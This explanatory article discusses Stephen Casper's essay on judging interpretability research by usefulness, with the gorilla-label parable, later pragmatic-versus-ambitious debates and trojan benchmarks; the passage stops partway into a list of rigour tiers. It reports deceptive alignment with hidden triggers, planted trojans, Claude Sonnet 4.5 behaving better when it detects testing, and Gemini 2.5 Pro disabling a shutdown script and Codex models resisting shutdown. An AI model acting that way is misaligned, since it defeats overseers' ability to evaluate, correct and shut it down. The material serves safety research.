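# Stephen Casper's "EIS II: What is 'Interpretability'?" and the engineering criteria for interpretability research

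## What the post says

*EIS II: What is "Interpretability"?* is a short essay from February 2023 by Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about how to judge interpretability research, which tries to explain what a trained model does and why. Casper argues that for an engineer, interpretability is only a means to an end. He considers its tools interchangeable with the other techniques people use to describe, evaluate and debug models, so he thinks they should all meet the same standard, under which an interpretation is good to the extent that it is useful. With this rule, the engineer's criterion for short, he objects to what he calls grading on different curves, or holding methods that serve the same purpose to different standards. He chiefly has in mind mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations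 inside it, and he denies that it is uniquely important for making AI safe.

The essay appeared on the Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers publish and debate informal work. It was the second of twelve planned parts of the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS). Casper, who posts as scasper, opened the series on 9 February with *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* and published the twelfth part two weeks later. He added three more parts in May 2024, October 2024 and March 2025. The last is titled "A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability".

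Casper works in the field he criticizes. Before the post, he co-wrote *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) with Räuker, Ho and colleagues. It surveys more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks. Two years after the post, he co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) with Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Harvard Kennedy School now lists him as an assistant professor of public policy.

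### What there is to interpret

A neural network uses a long chain of arithmetic to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. The input enters as numbers, which layers of simple units called neurons combine and pass on until the last layer produces the output. Each connection between neurons has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how heavily the connection counts. During training, a program runs through a large collection of examples and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the outputs. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a gorilla, and whatever rule the network follows is spread across its weights. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that a person looking inside sees "vast matrices of billions of numbers".

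Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how the model works from those numbers. Its typical result is a circuit, a part of a network that researchers claim performs an identifiable task. Amodei gives an early example from image models, where a neuron that responds to cars draws on neurons that respond to wheels, and treats wheels in the lower part of the picture as evidence for a car. In a language model, a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas activates a "Dallas" feature, which activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". Such clear cases are in the minority. Most single neurons in language models respond to many unrelated words and concepts, because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them, which researchers call superposition.

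AI safety researchers invest in this work because the usual way of checking a model, which is to score it on a test set of examples kept out of training, has a known weakness. In the introduction to the sequence, Casper points out that a test score is only a proxy for how the model will perform in use, and that test sets can even reward bad solutions. For example, if the training and test photographs both lack certain kinds of images, a model can score well and still be badly wrong about those images.

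Harder cases involve out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the data used to train or test the model. A trojan is a behaviour that someone plants in a model and that stays hidden until the input contains a particular trigger. A tester who never uses the trigger won't see it. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training while holding aims it would act on later, so good behaviour under observation is no evidence of safety. Amodei likens the problem to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. In an interview with Filan (2023) for the podcast AXRP, Casper called interpretability one of a small set of approaches that could characterise problems of this kind. He also said that its everyday use is finding bugs and guiding their repair, and that other methods can do both too.

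Interest in interpretability was growing fast when Casper wrote. The introduction cites a dataset of 5,199 interpretability papers and describes 2022 as an inflection point for the AI safety community. But Casper complained of "a significant gap between this research and engineering applications."

### Alice and Bob

In the second post, Casper argues through a parable. In 2015, users found that Google software had labelled Black people as gorillas. He imagines two researchers who try to understand and correct the fault.

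Alice is an extremely skilled mechanistic interpretability researcher. After what the post calls a heroic amount of effort, she identifies a set of neurons and weights that seem to take part in detecting human and gorilla faces and bodies. She works out a detailed hypothesis about the mechanism and publishes a paper with five types of evidence for it. Another researcher later tests the hypothesis by making an edit to the model that should remove the fault if Alice is right. The hypothesis turns out to be imperfect, and the edited model classifies many gorillas as humans.

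Bob knows nothing about neural networks. He looks at the training data, notices a striking lack of Black people, and suggests retraining the model on more representative data. This mostly fixes the fault and has no side effects.

Alice's failure is realistic. Räuker and colleagues list several ways a careful reading of neurons can go wrong. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, so a description that fits the examples a researcher looked at may be incomplete. The effect of changing one neuron can also depend on the context and on which other neurons change with it. Alice had five types of evidence that certain neurons respond to gorillas, but that was not enough to predict what the whole network would do after an edit. She did not test such a prediction until she made the edit.

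Casper writes that complex methods may sometimes be necessary and that Alice's work might still lead to something useful later. But he argues that in this case her clever, publishable approach was harder and more likely to fail than the simple one, and that her effort and sophistication should earn her no credit in the comparison.

### What Google did

Only the start of the parable really happened. The software developer Jacky Alciné found that the new Google Photos app had labelled pictures of himself and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, and according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015), its chief social architect, Yonatan Zunger, added that the company had also had problems with "people of all races being labelled as dogs". That remark does not quite fit Bob's diagnosis, since a shortage of Black faces would not explain why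 the app labelled people of all races as dogs.

Google's visible remedy was to remove the label, which was neither Alice's solution nor Bob's. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reports that searching a collection of 40,000 images in the app returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", although searches for baboons, gibbons and orangutans worked well. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked "gorilla" after the 2015 incident and was also blocking the other three terms. The block seems to have widened by 2023. In a 44-image test for The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), the app also missed baboons and orangutans, and lemurs were the only primates it could find. Google told the newspaper that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh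 the risk of harm."

A reader raised this point in the comments on Casper's post, and joked that it proved the superiority of one mechanistic technique, noticing that the model is able to say "gorilla" at all. The joke is a partly fair objection to the parable, because deleting a label reliably prevents the insult without new data or any understanding of the network. But the classifier is still no better at telling people from gorillas, and users lose a function. Margaret Mitchell, a co-founder of Google's Ethical AI group who worked with the Photos team after the incident, defended the removal to the New York Times on the grounds that people seldom need to label a gorilla and a mistake does a great deal of harm. Her argument is respectable by the engineer's criterion, and it favours a third researcher missing from the parable, one who deletes the label.

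There is decent evidence for Bob's diagnosis, but no public evidence that his fix worked. Two former Google employees told the New York Times that the company had put too few photos of Black people into the training collection and had not asked enough employees to try the feature before release. A spokesman said that Google had since improved the technology, in part by diversifying its image datasets, but the company never let users judge the result. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, could only speculate that Google's software might now be able to tell primates from people.

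Adding underrepresented people to a dataset is not always as simple as it sounds. In 2019 Google tried to add people with dark skin to the data for a facial-recognition feature on Android phones, and its contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students to collect the scans. Google executives called the episode "very disturbing".

Casper's parable describes a coherent and quite plausible case in which a detailed account of a mechanism is less useful than a look at the data. That is enough to refute the claim that mechanistic understanding must always be the better guide to a repair, but it can't show how often such cases occur. Casper decided that Alice's edit would backfire and Bob's retraining would succeed, and he could just as easily have written the reverse. He also chose a fault that users had already found and whose cause was plain from the training data. The parable therefore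 compares two ways of repairing a known fault. It doesn't show which method is better at discovering faults that nobody has noticed, which is much of what safety researchers want interpretability for.

### A discarded definition and five statements

Casper says that in an earlier draft of the post he defined an interpretability tool as any method that helps people predict or describe "something novel about a system" better than before. He still finds this definition acceptable but no longer cares about any particular one, because "interpretability" is "not a term of any fundamental importance to an engineer."

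The discarded draft definition was already broader than the one Räuker and colleagues had used in their survey. They defined an interpretability method as a process that characterises an AI system's computations in terms humans can understand, and they covered only methods for studying a network's internals. They left out black-box techniques, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, but insisted that these were no less valuable. The draft definition doesn't mention computations, so a method can meet it without examining the model's internals. Casper goes further in the published post. He asks whether measuring test performance, constructing an adversarial example, pruning a model or making a prediction from its dataset is the same thing as interpretability, and answers, "Pretty much." He then lists five statements that someone might make about a model, all of which he considers insights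 of a common type.

The first is that the model handles 85% of the data correctly. This is an ordinary test score. It can be used to predict how often the model will err on similar data, but not to identify which cases make up the other 15%.

The next example of an interpretation is an adversarial example, which shows that a certain small alteration to a given input makes the model fail. The alteration is often a faint pattern that looks like noise to a person. In the interview with Filan, Casper explained why finding one counts as an interpretation. In an experiment he places in 2019, researchers altered images so that a model would take them for another class, labelled them as that class, and trained a new network on them. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a human, yet the new network did meaningfully well on ordinary, unaltered images. The faint patterns must therefore carry real information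 about what a picture shows, which networks pick up and people do not. Someone who finds an alteration that fools a model has thus learned something about what the model responds to.

According to the third statement, removing 90% of the weights reduced the model's performance by only 2%. Engineers call this pruning and usually do it to make models smaller. Räuker and colleagues consider this result a hazard for interpretation because it means that many of the weights a researcher might try to explain contribute almost nothing.

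The fourth, from Bob, is that the model probably has a particular bias because the dataset has it. A person can say this without running the model, so it would not have counted under the survey's definition.

In the fifth, Alice says that a circuit of certain neurons and weights seems to be responsible for some behaviour. It is the only one of the five that most people in the field would call mechanistic interpretability, but Casper gives it no special status.

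These statements differ in what a person needs in order to make them and in how certain they are. The first is a measurement, while the last two are hedged with "probably" and "seems". Casper writes that each is a valid insight if it helps people learn something they want to learn about a model or do something they want to do with it. He quotes Krishnan's philosophical paper *Against Interpretability* (2020) in support of starting from such ends.

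Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research organisation Redwood Research, commented under the introduction that Casper seemed reluctant to define interpretability and, if anything, used a very broad definition. Greenblatt was unsure what would fall outside it. Under the second post, someone asked for examples of alignment research that is not interpretability research. The reply was that most alignment research is interchangeable with interpretability work, but that most work on outer alignment, roughly the problem of giving a model the right objective, is different enough to count.

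Casper demands that practical work eventually produce "actionable insights that help us better design, develop, or deploy models", and he counts anything that helps as fair game. This is the closest the post comes to a test, and it does not define interpretability, set a benchmark, or include any experiments or scores. A researcher who accepts the demand would know to compare Alice with Bob, but not which tasks to use or how large an advantage over the baseline (the simpler or established method) would justify the extra effort. Casper left those questions to later parts of the sequence.

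## Is interpretability only a means to an end?

Casper does not set out the argument of *EIS II* step by step, but it comes to this:

1. People want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as finding or fixing a fault in a model.
2. Other methods can serve the same purposes.
3. Methods that serve the same purpose should meet the same standard.
4. So a method deserves no extra credit for belonging to the category "interpretability".

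Casper draws on the philosopher Krishnan, whose *Against Interpretability* disputes the common belief that machine learning has a "black box problem". Krishnan argues that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a proposed technical definition captures what people mean by them. People usually want an interpretation for a further purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and they can often achieve that purpose without one. Those who focus on interpretability are "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself", and so overlook other solutions. For example, a bank can check whether its lending model discriminates by comparing the model's decisions across groups of applicants, without knowing how the model reaches them.

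Casper calls interpretability tools "entirely fungible" with other techniques, which is a stronger claim than Krishnan's about "many cases". The two also have different purposes in mind. Krishnan is concerned with problems like discrimination, which people can detect by collecting enough of a model's decisions. A model that behaves well only during testing would pass that kind of check, so Krishnan's argument supports Casper's claim less for the failures that most worry safety researchers.

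### Understanding for its own sake

Some researchers would reject the argument's premise because they think understanding is worth having whether or not anyone uses it. At a July 2025 workshop on "actionable" interpretability, someone asked a panel how the field could show other researchers that it was useful. One panellist replied, half-jokingly, that people who didn't believe in scientific understanding could go and add more GPUs. The audience applauded, though every panellist then admitted the matter was more complicated.

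Casper has little objection to this attitude. He told Filan that he would never argue that basic discoveries about networks are useless, and that he just emphasises them less than others do. Someone who studies neural networks only out of curiosity has no reason to adopt the engineer's criterion. But AI safety motivates many studies in mechanistic interpretability, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). People who justify their work by its contribution to safety have accepted that it is a means to an end.

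A more serious objection is that understanding proves useful in ways nobody can predict. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, compares AI researchers who see no need for theory to structural engineers who see no need for models of wind shear. Potts, a linguist at Stanford, recalls that people considered number theory irrelevant until modern encryption came along, and that they once mocked neural networks as a dead end. He also gives examples from interpretability. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what an image network responds to, and used it to find a classifier that beat the best of its day. Later, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern using its earlier occurrences, led to better models of a different design.

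These are good reasons to fund the research, but they all appeal to its usefulness, so they support the idea that interpretability is a means to an end. The list of once-obscure fields also contains only the ones that succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how many stayed useless.

Potts admits that he still has no success story for safety. He gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People detected the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, neither step used circuit analysis. If his own livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would pay for a massive amount of adversarial testing of its behaviour. He would also make "a serious long-term investment in interpretability", because he expects those tests to start failing as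 the stakes rise.

In the interview, Casper gave three reasons for putting applications first. Very powerful AI might arrive soon. Most interpretability research in the safety community was already aimed at basic understanding, so he wanted to move the field toward a balance between that and applications. And researchers who only explore get weak signals about whether they are making progress. He also doubted that basic science alone would produce rigorous and useful understanding, since deep learning has advanced more by experiment than by theory, and interpretability researchers had been saying much the same things since about 2017.

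That was in 2023, and some theorists are now more hopeful. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) credits mechanistic interpretability with finding concrete phenomena that theorists can try to explain from first principles. These findings contribute to science, but they are still some way from being a tool that an engineer could use.

Elsewhere in the sequence, Casper calls exploratory work critical and says engineers do it all the time. He objects only to its taking up most of the effort. He also asks researchers to be honest when their work is exploratory and to be able to explain how it could plausibly lead to something practical. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post from Google DeepMind, criticized this sort of requirement by asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting the uses of their theories before inventing them. The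 commenter is probably right that such predictions would often be wrong. But Casper asks only for a plausible story, which almost anyone who studies how networks work can supply, so his condition would exclude very little. The main disagreement is over how much of the field's work should be exploratory, and neither side has a way to calculate the right share.

### Lenient treatment for a young technology

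Someone could accept that interpretability is a means to an end and still think it deserves a gentler standard for now. A commenter on Casper's post made this case by analogy with electric cars. Early models were worse than petrol cars in every respect except their theoretical promise, and people judged them by a separate standard. Electric cars still have their own races in Formula E. Most people are now impressed by electric cars, so perhaps the gentler standard was worthwhile. The commenter acknowledged that selling cars to consumers differs from helping engineers.

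The analogy is a good argument for funding research. A government can subsidise electric cars because it expects them to improve, and a funder can support circuits research for the same reason. But a driver choosing between two cars for a long journey tomorrow has to compare their ranges by the same standard. Casper's rule is about choosing a method to use on a model, where leniency would mean relying on the worse tool. He was fairly lenient about the field's prospects, and told Filan that its shortage of reliable tools was "kind of okay" in research so new.

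Leniency also needs a time limit, or at least some sign of improvement. Electric cars had measurable ranges and prices, so buyers could see them catching up with petrol cars. Without similar comparisons between interpretability tools and their baselines, a funder can't tell a young technology from one that will never work.

### Deceptive alignment

The claim that other methods can do the same job as interpretability is hardest to defend for deceptive alignment. If a model that hides its aims passes every behavioural test, examining its internals may be the only way to detect the deception. Casper anticipates this objection and replies in two ways.

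Casper first points out that the objection concerns only deceptive alignment, which is one kind of inner alignment failure. In such a failure, a model learns an aim other than the one its developers trained it to pursue. A model's aims can also go wrong in other ways, and AI can be unsafe even when its aims are not misaligned. AI could therefore do immense harm without deceiving anyone, and Casper sees no reason to limit work on such harms to mechanistic methods. He is right, but a small class of failures can still account for much of the danger, and he accepts that deception is probably a big concern.

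In *EIS VIII* (2023), he also denies that mechanistic interpretability is the only method suited to addressing deception, using a thought experiment from Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. A model wants to take over the world but can't tell whether it is still in training, so it behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. Factoring the number is so hard that testers can't supply the answer, and anyone who shows it to the model is probably doing so long after its release.

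The usual definition of deceptive alignment, by Hubinger and colleagues, requires the model to have a goal that extends beyond the next training update, to understand that training is selecting it for some objective, and to expect modification if it falls short. Casper thinks these conditions are useful to someone trying to avoid building such a model, but matter much less to an engineer who already has one and needs to debug it. That engineer faces bad behaviour that has a hard-to-find trigger and probably comes from a substantial amount of circuitry inside the network. Trojans present the same problem, so Casper urges safety researchers to build on existing methods for detecting and removing them. Trojans are also the basis of the test in a benchmark he co-developed.

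Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, argued that deception differs from a trojan in several ways. A person looking for a trojan in an image classifier can be told which wrong label it produces, but nobody can say as precisely what deception would look like. The features behind a trojan sometimes have unusual statistics, while deception would come out of the model's normal reasoning. A deceptive model might not even have a trigger. It could help people when that was the best way to manage them and harm them when that worked better, without any sudden internal change. Casper agreed with much of this and added a note to the post that existing trojan research does not seem to address a gradual turn. He also granted that knowing what deception looks like might be the most important part of the problem, but considered it a separate problem.

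Steiner's points weaken the comparison with trojans, but they give little support to mechanistic interpretability. A researcher who traces circuits also has to know which circuits would count as deceptive.

Casper's preferred alternative is latent adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave, then train it to behave well on them. In the latent version, they search for disturbances to the network's internal activity instead. Suppose a single neuron detects the factors of RSA-2048. Developers can't type in the factors, but they may find a disturbance that switches on the neuron and produces bad behaviour. Casper calls the result a synthetic hallucination. The developers then train the model to behave well despite it.

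Filan was not convinced that this avoids the need for mechanistic understanding. Almost any output is right in some situation, so developers would have to know what the model was hallucinating before they could say it had responded badly. Casper conceded that developers who could always recognise bad behaviour could filter it out. But he expected that having people check every output would be too inefficient, so he still wanted to train the models themselves to be more robust. This is a reasonable defence of latent adversarial training as an extra tool, but it doesn't fully answer Filan, because a person still has to judge whether the behaviour was bad.

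Casper's statements about deception are hard to reconcile. In *EIS VIII* he doubts that mechanistic interpretability will be necessary or sufficient for fixing deception. Yet he told Filan that mechanistic interpretability and latent adversarial training are "uniquely equipped" to handle it, and the sequence's closing summary makes both points. The two claims are consistent if he means that the methods are unique as a pair, so neither is the only option.

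But on that reading Casper gives up part of his argument, because both methods work on a model's internals. Alice's circuit then has one substitute when the problem is deception, and it is neither Bob's look at the dataset nor a score on a test set. So the claim that interpretability tools are "entirely fungible" with all the others is too strong by his own account. He can still say that nobody should assume tracing circuits is the best way to use a model's internals.

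Access to the internals does not guarantee success, either. Filan mentioned a result he had heard from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that in the worst case someone can plant a backdoor in a two-layer network that is as hard to find as a difficult graph problem is to solve, even with access to all the weights. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still found it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to deal with the crucial failures that behavioural methods miss.

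Even if mechanistic interpretability turned out to be the only method that works on deception, that would not be a reason to judge it by a separate standard. It would do best by the ordinary standard, since a tool that catches deceptive models is extremely useful and the other methods would have failed. But the comparison is hard to run, because testers need deceptive models whose hidden behavior they already know, and the models they build may differ from real deceptive models in the ways Steiner described.

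### The pragmatic turn

Part of the field has since moved a long way towards Casper's position. On 1 December 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, announced that the team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* names Casper among those who made some of its points earlier. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then looks for a proxy task that it can measure on today's models to track progress on that problem. It tries the simplest methods first. One reason for the change was the team's experience in 2024 with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to represent a model's activity as a few understandable features.

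Nanda described a favourite example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on prompts about being tested with its activity on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference as the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nanda called these "incredibly stupid methods" and said that the long effort to understand networks completely had contributed nothing.

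The example is impressive, but it also shows why someone might want more understanding. The DeepMind team notes that the subtracted activity could contain something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have caused some of the bad behaviour they measured. The team doesn't believe this happened, but ruling it out would require understanding the model's internals well enough to know what the subtracted activity represents.

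In another case, the team did not need to examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. This result fits Bob's view, although some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown in later tests even with the clearer instruction.

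Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, had already given a different reason to care about applications. He worries that insights about networks can be illusory. Researchers once used saliency maps to show which parts of an image a classifier relied on, and the maps looked convincing until others found that a network with random weights produced equally convincing ones. Marks therefore wants researchers to show that their insights help with a task whose goal isn't defined in terms of interpretability, and to beat other methods given the same resources. The task can be a toy one, because he wants evidence that the insights are real.

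Marks applies the test to his own work. He and his colleagues had trained a classifier to identify people's professions from short biographies, using data in which profession was correlated with gender. They then switched off the parts of the network that seemed related to gender. Marks later learned that deleting gendered words from the biographies before training works about as well. His argument should persuade even people who value understanding for its own sake, since they presumably want their understanding to be correct.

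Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal of full mechanistic understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which is slow and can mislead. He compares full understanding to switching to a proper debugger and suddenly noticing many wrong assumptions. He also expects future AI to be very different from current models, and thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

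Gao's reasons are about debugging and safety, so he and Nanda both treat interpretability as a means to an end. They disagree about how long to wait for results and what counts as progress in the meantime. Gao would measure whether explanations of a model's features are accurate and whether a proposed circuit accounts for the behaviour it is meant to explain. He reports that in 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour, and that his team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This is real progress, though he notes that his team trained new models to be easier to understand. But it is progress on the field's own measures, and it would not count under Marks's test until it helped with something else.

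Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible" and that he has no watertight definition of it. The DeepMind team accepts that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration, and wants some of the field to keep pursuing them. It lets its own researchers follow their curiosity, but aims to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything that helps with an objective task.

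*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* replies that such checks will crowd out understanding. It argues that researchers who use a model's internals take on extra work while competing with people who only want to improve a metric and can use any shortcut, so the research that survives will be whatever improved the metric. The extra work is a weak objection, because an engineer should count the work a method requires. The worry about which research survives is more serious, especially for research that takes years. It applies less to the DeepMind team's rules as written, because a researcher can pass by making a prediction from a hypothesis about the model and showing that it comes true.

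Jacob Steinhardt proposes a compromise in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025). He thinks the pragmatists are right to ground their work in actual behaviour but neglect how networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones. He thinks the ambitious camp takes this structure seriously, but that its programme is very indirect and potentially impossible. He would train an AI assistant to predict what a model will do from its internal activity. One part of his system compresses that activity into a short list of concepts, and a second part answers people's questions using only that list. The assistant might understand the model thoroughly while people get answers they can check. It is less clear that people would then understand the model themselves, since they would be relying on a second network to explain the first.

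The pragmatists also have difficulty knowing when success on a proxy task will carry over to anything else. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If researchers change its internal activity and it refuses more often, they have shown that the change works under the conditions they tested, but not that it will work against a new way of tricking the model or that they have found the mechanism behind refusal. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state what they are measuring and the assumptions under which the result should hold elsewhere. Safety engineers need this too, because the most important attacks and failures may be ones nobody thought to include in the proxy task.

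## What counts as useful

In the next post of the sequence, Casper starts to explain what "useful" means in practice. He notes that researchers usually have no correct answer to check an interpretation against. If someone proposes that a group of neurons detects faces, nobody can look up what those neurons really do, so researchers have often accepted explanations that seem right to them. Casper objects that this treats hypotheses as conclusions. It also favours methods that explain mechanisms simple enough to grasp easily, and it lets researchers publish their best examples, although safety depends on how a method performs in average and bad cases.

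Measurements don't help much if they have no connection with practical use. Some researchers score a tool on the same quantity they trained it to optimise, and others invent a measure for a single paper, which lets them pick one that makes their method look good. Casper looked at all four papers with "interpretability" in their titles at NeurIPS 2021, the largest AI conference, and found that none of them tied its method to anything of practical value. The sample is very small, and one of the papers was theoretical and didn't claim to offer a tool. But Casper didn't handpick the papers, and he admits to the same fault in some of his own earlier work.

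### The dog neuron

Casper uses an imaginary neuron in an image classifier to show what better evidence looks like. A researcher generates pictures that strongly activate the neuron, and they look like dogs. At this point, the claim that the neuron detects dogs is only a guess.

The researcher then runs photographs through the network and finds that the neuron responds more consistently to dogs than to anything else. This is a real test because the prediction could have failed, but Casper still considers it weak. A neuron can correlate with dogs while doing something more complicated, such as responding to fur or to the lawns where people photograph their dogs.

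Finally, the researcher removes the neuron. The network can no longer recognise dogs, even in out-of-distribution pictures, but does everything else as well as before. "Now we're talking!" Casper writes. The removal shows that the neuron is a cause of dog recognition and that its role is specific to dogs. Alice's account of the gorilla fault failed a similar test when another researcher edited the model.

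Few engineers want a classifier that can't recognize dogs, but the experiment is good evidence that the interpretation is correct. It also suggests that engineers could use the interpretation to remove an unwanted ability. To find out whether this method works well, the researcher would have to compare it with an ordinary alternative, such as briefly retraining the network on mislabelled images of dogs.

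### Three tasks

Casper wants benchmarks that measure how competitive a tool is at helping people or automated processes do one of three things:

1. Predict how a model will handle out-of-distribution inputs, for instance by finding a trojan or designing an input that makes the model fail.
2. Control what the model does by guiding edits to it, for instance by removing a trojan.
3. Replace the model, or part of it, with something simpler that does the same job, such as a decision tree or a short program.

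Casper says the list logically covers every possible approach, because an engineer can work with a system's inputs, change the system, or get rid of it.

Casper also complains that many tools have worked only on tiny networks doing toy problems, where an engineer could often use a simpler kind of model instead. Many also need immense expert labour, and he would rather have people check interpretations than produce them. He wants researchers to combine tools, since image recognition improved in the 2010s through many techniques used together. He also wants them to use the tools on real systems. Later in the sequence, he writes that the only thing better than a good benchmark is finding and verifying a problem in a real system, because researchers can't cherry-pick there and have to compete with every other way of finding faults.

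### The trojan benchmark

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for the first task in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 trojans in a standard image classifier and tested whether interpretability tools could help people find the triggers. A test set can miss a trojan, just as it can miss the faults that most worry safety researchers. But because the researchers planted the trojans, they know the triggers and can tell whether an interpretation is right.

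They planted each trojan by tampering with a small share of the training images. Four of the triggers were small patches. For example, pasting a smiley emoji anywhere in a picture made the network classify the picture as a bullfrog about 96% of the time. Another four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin spread over the whole image. The last four were ordinary objects. The researchers relabelled some photographs that already contained a fork as "cicada", and the network then gave that label to about 31% of new pictures with forks.

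They first tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image a network relies on. These tools can only find a trigger in images that contain it, so the researchers supplied those images. Most still struggled to do better than an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes and uses no information about the network.

The main test covered nine feature synthesis methods, which construct images meant to produce a chosen output and so don't need examples of the trigger. For each trojan, people saw ten of a method's images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. A thousand people took part, with 100 assigned to each method and another 100 shown the images from all nine. No single method's images led people to the right trigger more than half the time on average, and none of the methods worked for the style trojans.

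Showing people all nine sets of images gave the best overall result, but the advantage was not statistically significant. Casper calls this "an excellent example" of tools working better together, which is more than the data can support.

The results fit better with his claim that interpretability tools are interchangeable with other tools. The most successful methods came from research on adversarial attacks. Images made to activate internal neurons were less helpful than images made to activate the output for the wrong label. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that it is hard to learn about a model's overall behaviour by studying particular neurons.

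The test was easier than real debugging. Each method started from the label that the trojan produced, whereas an engineer looking for an unknown fault wouldn't know which label to investigate. People had only eight options to choose from. Networks also tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations. But the paper warns against dismissing a tool because it fails on 12 trojans and one kind of survey.

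A public competition then invited researchers to beat the best score of 49%. A team led by Yun did so with an improved version of one of the original methods (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). Entrants could also look for four secret trojans by any method. Yun's team identified all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Angus Nicolson also identified all four, using a method that turns a word into a direction in the network's internal activity and measures how strongly a label depends on it. Between the original study and the competition, several methods had helped people find all the patch and object trojans, but the style trojans remained hard to find.

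This is clear progress on a task that resembles debugging. However, both methods used a clean network for comparison, which an engineer with a faulty model will rarely have. Nicolson's automated version looks for concepts that matter to the trojaned network but not to a clean one, and Yun's team also used differences between the two.

### Recovering a hidden program

For the third task, Casper set a challenge in February 2023. He trained two small networks on labels produced by secret programs and asked people to recover the programs by working out how the networks functioned. He wanted researchers to solve a problem they had not picked themselves, because he thought all the earlier successes in mechanistic interpretability had been on convenient cases. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both within months, taking about 24 working hours to get the basic answer to each.

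The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper's program compared each image with a single picture of a "1". It gave the label 1 to images that were very similar to the picture or very different from it, and 0 to everything in between. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found 48 neurons that responded to the picture and 31 that responded to its negative. They tested their explanation with a method called causal scrubbing. They replaced the neurons' activity with activity from other images wherever the explanation implied that this shouldn't matter, and about 94% of the network's labels stayed the same.

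In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper calls this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. He also reports that, after Casper published the picture as a hint, one person found the program much as Bob would have, just by playing with the model, without any mechanistic work. Casper regrets giving the hint and is confident that the winners didn't need it.

The second network was a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and it labelled pairs of whole numbers *x* and *y*. The secret program kept a running score, adding 3 if *x*² was less than 200√*y*, subtracting 2 if *y*² was less than 600√*x*, and making two similar adjustments. It then gave the label 0 if the score was negative and 1 otherwise. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not recover the program, and they argued that nobody could, because the network had never learned it.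 The network had more or less memorised which regions of the grid of number pairs had which label, and filled in the gaps from nearby points.

Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk". He thinks success on hand-picked problems has encouraged people to believe that networks run neat programs internally, and he considers this network a counterexample. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't consider the missing program a failure, since they wanted to know what the network was doing and had mostly found out. Where the network gets the label wrong, the original program would be a worse guide to its behavior than their explanation.

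The challenge gives a mixed result as a test of replacement. A one-line rule agrees with the image network on about 96% of images, and a combination of two simple filters agrees with the transformer on about 91% of number pairs. An engineer would have to decide whether that much disagreement is acceptable. The challenge did not require anyone to show that taking the networks apart produced a better substitute than fitting a simple model to their outputs, so it did not test whether the approach was competitive. Casper calls both problems completely toy.

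### Five tiers

In October 2024, Casper added a ranking of interpretability research by rigour:

1. **Pontification.** Researchers look at their results and assert what they mean.
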